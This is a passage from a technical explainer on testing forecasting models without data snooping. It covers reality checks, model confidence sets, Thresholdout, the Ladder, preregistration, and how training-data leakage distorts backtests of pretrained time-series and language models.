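White's method treats every model as if it were as good as the benchmark, even one that forecast very poorly. Adding poor models can therefore raise the p-value of a good one. Peter Hansen's 2005 test reduces this problem. According to *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026), it gains power by re-centring the distribution of the maximum. A model that did much worse than the benchmark keeps its poor average in the artificial data, so it rarely produces the maximum. With 24 forecasts, "much worse" means more than about 1.5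 standard errors worse. Hansen also divides each average by its standard error, so that models with erratic errors don't dominate.

If 15 of the 20 models in the example had been far worse than the benchmark, Hansen's p-value would be close to 8% instead of 20%. An extension by Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf identifies which models beat the benchmark, while limiting the chance of even one false finding.

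Tests designed to have more power can fail to control their false rejection rate. *On the Size Control of the Hybrid Test for Predictive Ability* (2020) shows this for a later test that detects some differences that White's and Hansen's tests miss.

### A set of models instead of one winner

When there is no natural benchmark, the analyst may want to know which models could be the best. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, propose testing whether all the models are equally accurate. If the test rejects equal accuracy, the analyst drops the worst model and repeats the test on the rest until it no longer rejects. If every test uses a 5% significance level, the remaining set contains the best model with a probability of at least 95% in large samples. The repeated tests don't accumulate errors, because the procedure stops at the first test that fails to reject.

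In one illustration, successive tests give p-values of 0.01, 0.04, 0.02, 0.03, 0.07, 0.04, 0.11 and 0.25. At the 5% level, the analyst drops four models and stops at the fifth test. At the 10% level, the analyst drops six.

When a test period is short, the model confidence set is usually large. This is useful to know because one model in a table will always have the lowest MSE, even if the data can't separate the models. Hansen and colleagues also applied the method to the in-sample fit of 25 models of the US Federal Reserve's interest rate from 1979 to 2006. It ruled out the models that omitted the previous interest rate but could barely distinguish between the others.

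The choice between versions of the test matters. Hansen, Nason and Lunde (2014), *Corrigendum to "The Model Confidence Set"*, report that a programming error affected some of their simulations and their results on inflation forecasts. They now recommend the version based on the largest t-statistic between any two models, which gives smaller sets that still contain the best model as often as they should. The free software arch, documented in its *Module Reference*, includes the model confidence set, the reality check and the extensions by Hansen and by Romano and Wolf.

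### Trials that nobody recorded

All these corrections need a complete list of the models tried. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) points out that in modern machine learning the number of models tried is often implicit or hidden by an adaptive search. An analyst who tried 20 models in the example but listed only five would report a p-value of 8% instead of 20%, and no calculation on those five could reveal that 15 were missing.

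Even an accurate list of the models tried is too short if earlier scores influenced later models, because it omits the models that other scores would have led to. One response is to count everything that people might plausibly have tried. Sullivan, Timmermann and White (1998), in *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, did this by applying the reality check to 7,846 rules for using past share prices to decide when to buy and sell, with 100 years of data on the Dow Jones index. This approach relies less on memory, but the researcher still has to guess which rules others tried, and a longer list usually reduces the test's power.

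White also describes how a whole field could account for all the models it has tried. Researchers would share the data, the benchmark, the randomly drawn months, the best test statistic so far and the list of artificial maximums. A new team could then update the best statistic and the list for its own model without knowing what the earlier models were. The shared p-value would be right only if every team included its unsuccessful models too.

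### Thresholdout

Another approach is to limit what the analyst learns from each test. Dwork and colleagues designed a program called Thresholdout that stands between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst can study the fitting data freely, but can only ask the program about average scores between 0 and 1, such as the share of cases a model gets right. For each question, the program does the following:

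1. It computes the score on the fitting data and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds random noise, it returns the score on the fitting data. The analyst learns only that the scores roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with random noise added, and reduces a fixed budget by one.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

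The technique of adding noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without revealing any one person's data. Here it limits how much any single observation can influence the answers, so the analyst can't tailor a model to the particular cases in the holdout set. If the holdout set is large and its observations are independent, the program can accurately answer a very large number of questions, as long as few of them use any of the budget.

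Dwork and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 10,000 cases for fitting, 10,000 for the holdout set and 10,000 variables. They assigned each case to one of two classes at random, so no model could be expected to classify more than half of new cases correctly. The simulated analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the class was large enough and had the same sign in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in the fitting data into one model. With an ordinary holdout set, this model classified more than 63% of cases correctly in both sets. The holdout score was misleadingly high because the analyst had also used the holdout set to select the variables.

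With Thresholdout at a threshold of 0.04, the analyst's accuracy estimate was valid, although it could be off by up to four percentage points. In a second experiment, 20 of the variables were weakly related to the class. The analyst still found a good model with Thresholdout, so the method prevented false discoveries without hiding the real pattern.

### The Ladder

Competitions face a similar problem, because entrants see their scores on a public leaderboard and adjust their models. Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, uses one part of the hidden data for the public leaderboard and another part for the final ranking. This protects the final ranking, but the public scores can still become too optimistic.

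*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes protecting the public scores too, by showing an entrant a new score only if it clearly improves on that entrant's previous best. Otherwise the leaderboard keeps showing the old score. In the practical version, the improvement must be larger than one standard error of the difference between the two entries. For two forecasts scored over 24 months, with an error correlation of 0.9, one standard error is about 18% of the noise variance. Small lucky gains stay hidden, so the entrant can't build on them.

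Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder and an ordinary leaderboard with precise scores against the majority-vote procedure described earlier, using random answers for 4,000 hidden cases. The ordinary leaderboard showed a large false improvement. The Ladder showed an improvement no larger than expected from the luckiest random entry. Each new record on the Ladder makes the next one harder to reach by luck, so the attacker has few successful entries to combine.

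They also replayed 1,785 entries from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard. Entrants had hardly overfitted in that competition, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm to a normal contest, but not that it prevents overfitting.

Entrants can weaken the protection by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed to keep the error below ε grows in proportion to M/ε³ for M accounts, ignoring logarithmic factors. Twenty accounts therefore need about 20 times as much data as one, and halving the error takes about eight times as much. Research teams that share a benchmark and read each other's results are much like one entrant with many accounts.

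### What these guarantees mean for a short series

The guarantees for Thresholdout and the Ladder assume independent observations and scores within a fixed range. Neighbouring months are rarely independent, and squared errors have no upper limit. The guarantees also require far more data than most forecasters have. If an analyst tests 20 models and wants every reported share of correct forecasts to be within ten percentage points of the truth, with 95% probability, the Ladder's formula requires about 28,000 independent cases. Thresholdout's requires more than a million, even with a budget of one. With 24 cases, the Ladder guarantees nothing, because its formula allows an error of more than 100 percentage points.

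These formulas cover the worst case, and Dwork and colleagues write that the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use. Short series pose a more basic problem for Thresholdout. Over 24 independent months, chance alone typically moves the share of correct forecasts by about ten percentage points. A model with no overfitting would therefore cross a threshold of four points about 70% of the time, and the budget would soon run out. If the series has changed since the fitting period, the scores will differ for that reason too.

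A stricter rule works better for a short series. A colleague or a program keeps the test data and tells the analyst only whether each model significantly beats the benchmark. The analyst stops at the first "yes". If the analyst may try up to 20 models, each test uses a significance level of 5%/20, or 0.25%.

This limits the false rejection rate to 5% even if the analyst revises the model after every failure. Every answer before the first "yes" is "no", so the analyst's tenth model is always the one they would build after nine failures. There is only one such model, whereas there were trillions of possibilities when the analyst could see the scores. The same reasoning applies to each of the 20 models, so they are in effect a list fixed in advance.

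The rule is a special case of SparseValidate, another method by Dwork and colleagues. SparseValidate does not need independent observations, but each significance test must still allow for serial correlation. The main drawback is lower power. With 24 test months and an error correlation of 0.9, a model's MSE would have to be a little over 40% below the benchmark's to pass, compared with roughly 26% in a single planned test.

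### Waiting for new outcomes

The most reliable solution is to test on outcomes that did not exist when the analyst chose the model. The analyst freezes the model, waits for new outcomes, and scores its forecasts against them. The analyst can still re-estimate the coefficients every month, provided they fix the rule for doing so at the start.

The wait can be very long. For forecasts one step ahead, the table converts the earlier estimates of 95 and 370 independent forecasts, the numbers needed to detect a real 20% reduction in MSE four times out of five, into waiting times:

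| Frequency of forecasts | Error correlation 0.9 | Error correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 3 months | 1 year |
| Weekly | 2 years | 7 years |
| Monthly | 8 years | 31 years |
| Quarterly | 24 years | 93 years |

Forecasting many series at once can shorten the wait, but only to the extent that different events affect different series. If the same strike or heatwave affects a hundred shops in one city, they give much less evidence than a hundred independent series would.

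### Registering forecasts in advance

An analyst can let others verify that a model was frozen by registering its forecasts, or the program that makes them, with someone who records the date. The registration should include the benchmark, the test dates, the score and the rule for deciding which model is better. For official statistics, it should specify whether the forecasts will be compared with the first published figure or a later revision. An analyst who wants to keep the forecasts secret can publish a hash, a short code computed from the forecast file. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the code to check that the forecasts haven't changed.

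Registration takes little work beyond the wait, but it doesn't prevent selective reporting. White describes a fraud in which someone tells half of a mailing list that the market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. Each week, the sender drops the people who got the wrong forecast and splits the rest in half again. If the list starts with 10,240 people, ten of them will get ten correct forecasts in a row. The sender made every forecast in advance, so a register is convincing only if it shows all of an analyst's forecasts, including the unsuccessful ones.

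### Competitions on future data

A competition can solve this problem if the organiser closes entries before the outcomes occur and publishes every score. The organiser then has the complete list of entries required for the reality check and the model confidence set. Discarding other models before entering does not bias the test, because entrants must choose without seeing the outcomes.

The winner's score is still likely to be too good, because it is the best of many. A second round on later outcomes would give an unbiased score for the first winner. Entrants can study the old scores and revise their models between rounds without biasing the next one, since those scores contain no information about outcomes that are still unpredictable. But each round takes as long as the first, so for monthly or slower data most competitions use past data that the organiser has withheld. Withheld data gives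 results immediately, but the organiser has to limit what entrants can learn from the scores, and entrants may already know what happened.

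## Where is the split point for a model pretrained on other data?

So far, the analyst has fitted every model to the series being forecast and could choose where the fitting data ended. With time-series foundation models, the analyst loses part of that choice. Developers train such a model once, on a large collection of series from many fields, and release it with its parameters fixed. The analyst then supplies the recent history of a new series and gets a forecast without any fitting. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 such models from leading conferences and journals.

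A backtest of a pretrained model therefore involves two cutoffs. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, give the example of a forecast for January 2010 that uses share returns up to December 2009 but comes from a model trained on data up to 2015. The analyst controls only the input cutoff, because the model's developer sets the training cutoff and may not disclose it.

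### Direct and indirect leakage

Meyer and colleagues distinguish two ways in which training data can leak information about a test period. Leakage is direct when the training data include the test series itself, and indirect when they include related series that cover the same dates. For example, a model trained on the German DAX share index through 2020 has learned the shape of that year's pandemic crash. If an analyst tests the model on the American S&P 500 over the same months, it may reproduce much of the fall, even if it never trained on that index.

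Direct leakage is common because developers and evaluators use the same public archives. Meyer and colleagues traced 401 datasets and found that only 6% had never been in any model's training data. In *TSFMAudit*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) checked the documented sources of six models against 137 datasets and found an overlap of 12 to 132 datasets per model.

Copies can be hard to recognise. One dataset in a popular archive is a subset of another, with every value divided by 1,000. An audit in *MarathonTS* (2026) found one of its test series under a different name in the training data of Google's TimesFM 3.0. For Timestral, a model from Mistral AI, the audit could only record "unknown" for such series, because the developers do not list the real data they used. Li and colleagues point out that a very low error is not proof that a model was trained on a series, because smooth, seasonal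 series are easy to forecast anyway.

Some benchmarks report what share of their tasks overlap with each model's training data. *TS-ICL* (2026) reports 0% for Amazon's Chronos-2. This is useful evidence against direct leakage, but the training data could still include related series from the same dates as the test data.

### A split point set by the newest model

Meyer and colleagues propose starting the test period after the last date in the training data of every model in the comparison. No training series can then cover the test dates, which prevents both kinds of leakage. The split point for all the models therefore depends on the model with the most recent training data.

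The resulting test can be very short. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* had no training cutoff for Timestral, so it used the day after the model's release, 16 October 2026, as the start of its clean test. This left the 14 forecast origins mentioned earlier. It also ran a longer test on 361 origins in 2025, but could not rule out leakage there.

| | 2025 test | Test after release |
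|---|---|---|
| Forecast origins | 361 | 14 |
| Smallest difference the test was designed to detect (percentage points of error) | 0.41 | 2.99 |
| Lead of the three pretrained models over the two baselines (percentage points) | 0.95–1.35 | 0.73–1.33 |

The leads were similar in the two tests, but the clean test was too short to confirm them. Under a rule set in advance, any difference below 2.99 points counted as "not determined". All six differences fell below that threshold, although four had p-values below 0.05. The rule was a sensible precaution with so few overlapping forecasts.

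### Rain gauges inside and outside the training data

Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, measured how much direct leakage might help a released model. The public training files of Chronos, the predecessor of Chronos-2, include daily rainfall from one group of American gauges but not from other gauges in the same national network. Yang and colleagues took 299 stretches of 576 days from the first group and 300 from the second, all from 2010–2014. They gave the model the first 512 days of each stretch and scored its forecast of the remaining 64 days. They also checked every value in the first group against the training files.

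Ordinary error measures were of little use here. About 73% of days were dry, so the median forecast was zero on most days, and one standard error measure was identical for small and large versions of Chronos on at least 97% of the stretches. Yang and colleagues instead used the model's training loss. Chronos sorts values into categories and gives each a probability, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the category that occurred.

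The loss was about 2% higher for gauges in the training files than for other gauges, even after adjusting for how hard each stretch was to forecast. It should have been lower if training on a gauge's record helped. For the version with 46 million parameters, the 95% interval ran from 4.8% lower to 9.6% higher, so the largest advantage consistent with the data was 4.8%. Across the four versions tested, this limit was between 4.8% and 5.2%, or between 5.2% and 5.7% after allowing for nearby gauges recording the same storms.

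Five models from other families, whose published training data do not list these gauges, also had higher losses on the first group. Rainfall at those gauges therefore seems to be harder to forecast, whether or not a model has trained on it. But the study could reliably detect only an advantage of at least 11.5%. The limit of about 5% is tighter only because the measured difference was in the opposite direction.

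In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues inserted copies of rainfall records into a training set and continued training six models on it. They counted how many times a model had to train on a record before its loss on that record fell clearly more than its loss on records outside the training set.

| Model | Exposures needed to detect an exact copy |
|---|---|
| Chronos, 709 million parameters | 8 |
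| TimesFM 1.0, 200 million | 9 |
| TimesFM 2.0, 500 million | 10 |
| Chronos, 46 million | 20 |
| Lag-Llama | 80 |
| Moirai, small version | None detected after 320 |

Yang and colleagues estimate that Chronos's original training used each day of a gauge's record about once on its own and about six times mixed with other series. It almost never used a particular 576-day stretch in full. This may explain why they found no advantage. The thresholds could be even higher in real pretraining, because the planted copies made up 19% of the training set and were the last thing the models trained on.

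The result for Chronos may not apply to TimesFM, whose developers trained it on several passes through the data. TimesFM was also the only family that clearly responded to near-copies of a record and to mixtures of the record with other series. Direct leakage also appears to have helped Moirai. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 study that retrained it without the benchmark's data and found that the original version scored better on most of the affected datasets. The two versions had different training collections, though, so leakage may not explain the whole difference.

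### Why an earlier estimate was higher

Meyer and colleagues estimated the effect of indirect leakage by training a small model from scratch on two versions of the same 484 series. Seven of the series were share indices, which ended in December 2019 in one version and in December 2020 in the other. Neither version included the S&P 500, the test series. From the start of the test to 1 May 2020, the average absolute error was 217 for the model trained on the shorter version and 190, about 12% lower, for the model trained on the longer one. For the rest of the year the errors were almost equal.

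That estimate is uncertain because the effect ranged from a 37% improvement to a 5% deterioration over ten training runs, and every run forecast the same crash. The share data began no earlier than 2015, so the model without the later data had no comparable crash to learn from. Part of the 12% may come from learning what crashes look like in general, which would be legitimate if the model had learned it from an earlier crash.

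The 12% estimate and the 5% limit are compatible because they measure different things. Meyer and colleagues measured the benefit of training on related series. The rainfall study compared gauges in the training files with gauges outside them, and both groups were open to indirect leakage. Half of the gauges outside the files were within 39 km of one inside, close enough to record many of the same storms. Any benefit from those storms largely cancels out in the comparison, so the 5% limit applies only to the extra benefit of training on the gauge's own record.

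The share-index experiment's conditions also favoured a larger effect, because share indices around the world fell together in the crash and the small model made between 5 and 20 passes through its few hundred series. The effect can be even larger when series are more closely related. Meyer and colleagues cite an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on passenger numbers in Madrid, where including bus, road and train data from the test dates reduced the error for the metro by 43%. The percentages are also not directly comparable, since a 5% change in Chronos's loss is not a 5% change in absolute error.

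### Before and after the training cutoff

Language models can also forecast time series, and their training text may describe what happened in the test period. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, present TimesX, a benchmark that lets researchers compare results before and after a model's cutoff. They split 120 weekly series of Google search activity at June 2024, the knowledge cutoff of two language models. For comparison, they included two forecasting models whose documented training data rule out leakage in both periods. The errors below are relative to a simple baseline forecast, and the last column is calculated from the rounded errors.

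| Model | Type | Error before June 2024 | Error after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | Language | 0.514 | 0.594 | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Language | 0.606 | 0.681 | 12.4% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Forecasting | 0.563 | 0.573 | 1.8% |
| Moirai-2.0 | Forecasting | 0.691 | 0.696 | 0.7% |

Liu and colleagues report 14.81% for Gemini, which doesn't match their rounded errors, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusion. The forecasting models' errors barely increased, so a general change in search activity is unlikely to explain the language models' much larger increases. The most accurate model also changed, from Gemini before the cutoff to TimesFM after it.

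Remembered outcomes may not explain all of the increase. A language model's general knowledge also goes out of date after its cutoff, which could make its forecasts worse even if it had never learned any of the answers. In either case, the later score is the better guide for someone deciding whether to use the model today.

### When later data are easier or harder

Comparing earlier and later periods can be badly misleading without models that leakage cannot have affected, because the series may have changed. Yang and colleagues avoided such a comparison for this reason. For gauges outside the training files, Chronos's loss was about 8% lower on rainfall from June 2024 onwards than on rainfall from 2010–2014. The later data were easier to forecast, which could have hidden a real benefit from leakage.

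In the Nordic electricity study, the later data were harder to forecast. The error of a conventional statistical model, fitted only to data from before each test, rose from 7.6% in 2025 to 9.3% in October 2026. The smallest Timestral model's error rose from 6.3% to 8.4%, which alone doesn't show that there was leakage in the earlier test. Its lead over the conventional model shrank by only 0.39 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance with 14 origins. Comparing the leads also assumes that the change in the data affected both models equally.

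Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the test dates fixed and changing the training cutoff. They used forecasting models that other researchers had trained in yearly versions, each on data up to the end of a different year. For each test month, they compared a version trained only on data from earlier years with versions whose training data ran to the end of that year or one or two years beyond it. Training on future data usually made forecasts of the American share market worse, with a higher MSE in 18 of 20 combinations of model and horizon. The effects were more mixed when the training data covered shares worldwide.

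One possible reason is that patterns from later markets did not suit earlier ones. Language models may gain more from future data, because news reports can state outcomes directly. *DatedGPT* (2026) also compares models with different yearly cutoffs. Its models predicted share returns from news headlines significantly better when they were trained on text from the outcome period. Chen and colleagues stress that a backtest with future training data is invalid even when those data make the forecasts worse, because nobody could have made those forecasts at the time.

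### How new models use up old test periods

A newly released model can make part of a test period unusable, even if no analyst has looked at a score. In the 120-month example, suppose a pretrained model has a training cutoff at month 96, so months 97 to 120 are a clean test. A competitor then releases a model trained on data up to month 114. The new model may have been fitted to months 97 to 114, so testing both models on those months could favour it. A fair comparison can now use only months 115 to 120, which doubles the standard error of each MSE.

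Unlike tuning on test data, this can happen without anyone trying to improve a score. Liu and colleagues call the result "short-lived validity". Collecting new data only postpones the problem. *It's TIME* (2026) introduced 50 new datasets for testing pretrained models, but developers can train later models on them. An analyst's private records, such as a shop's sales, are much less likely to leak directly, but they can still leak indirectly if a model has trained on other shops' sales from the same holidays or pandemic.

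Live benchmarks such as *TS-Arena* (2025) and *Impermanent* (2026) avoid both kinds of leakage by collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist, so the split point moves forward with the present. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scores each model only on tasks issued after it joined. A new model therefore starts with no record and can't be compared directly with an older one until both have forecast enough of the same dates.
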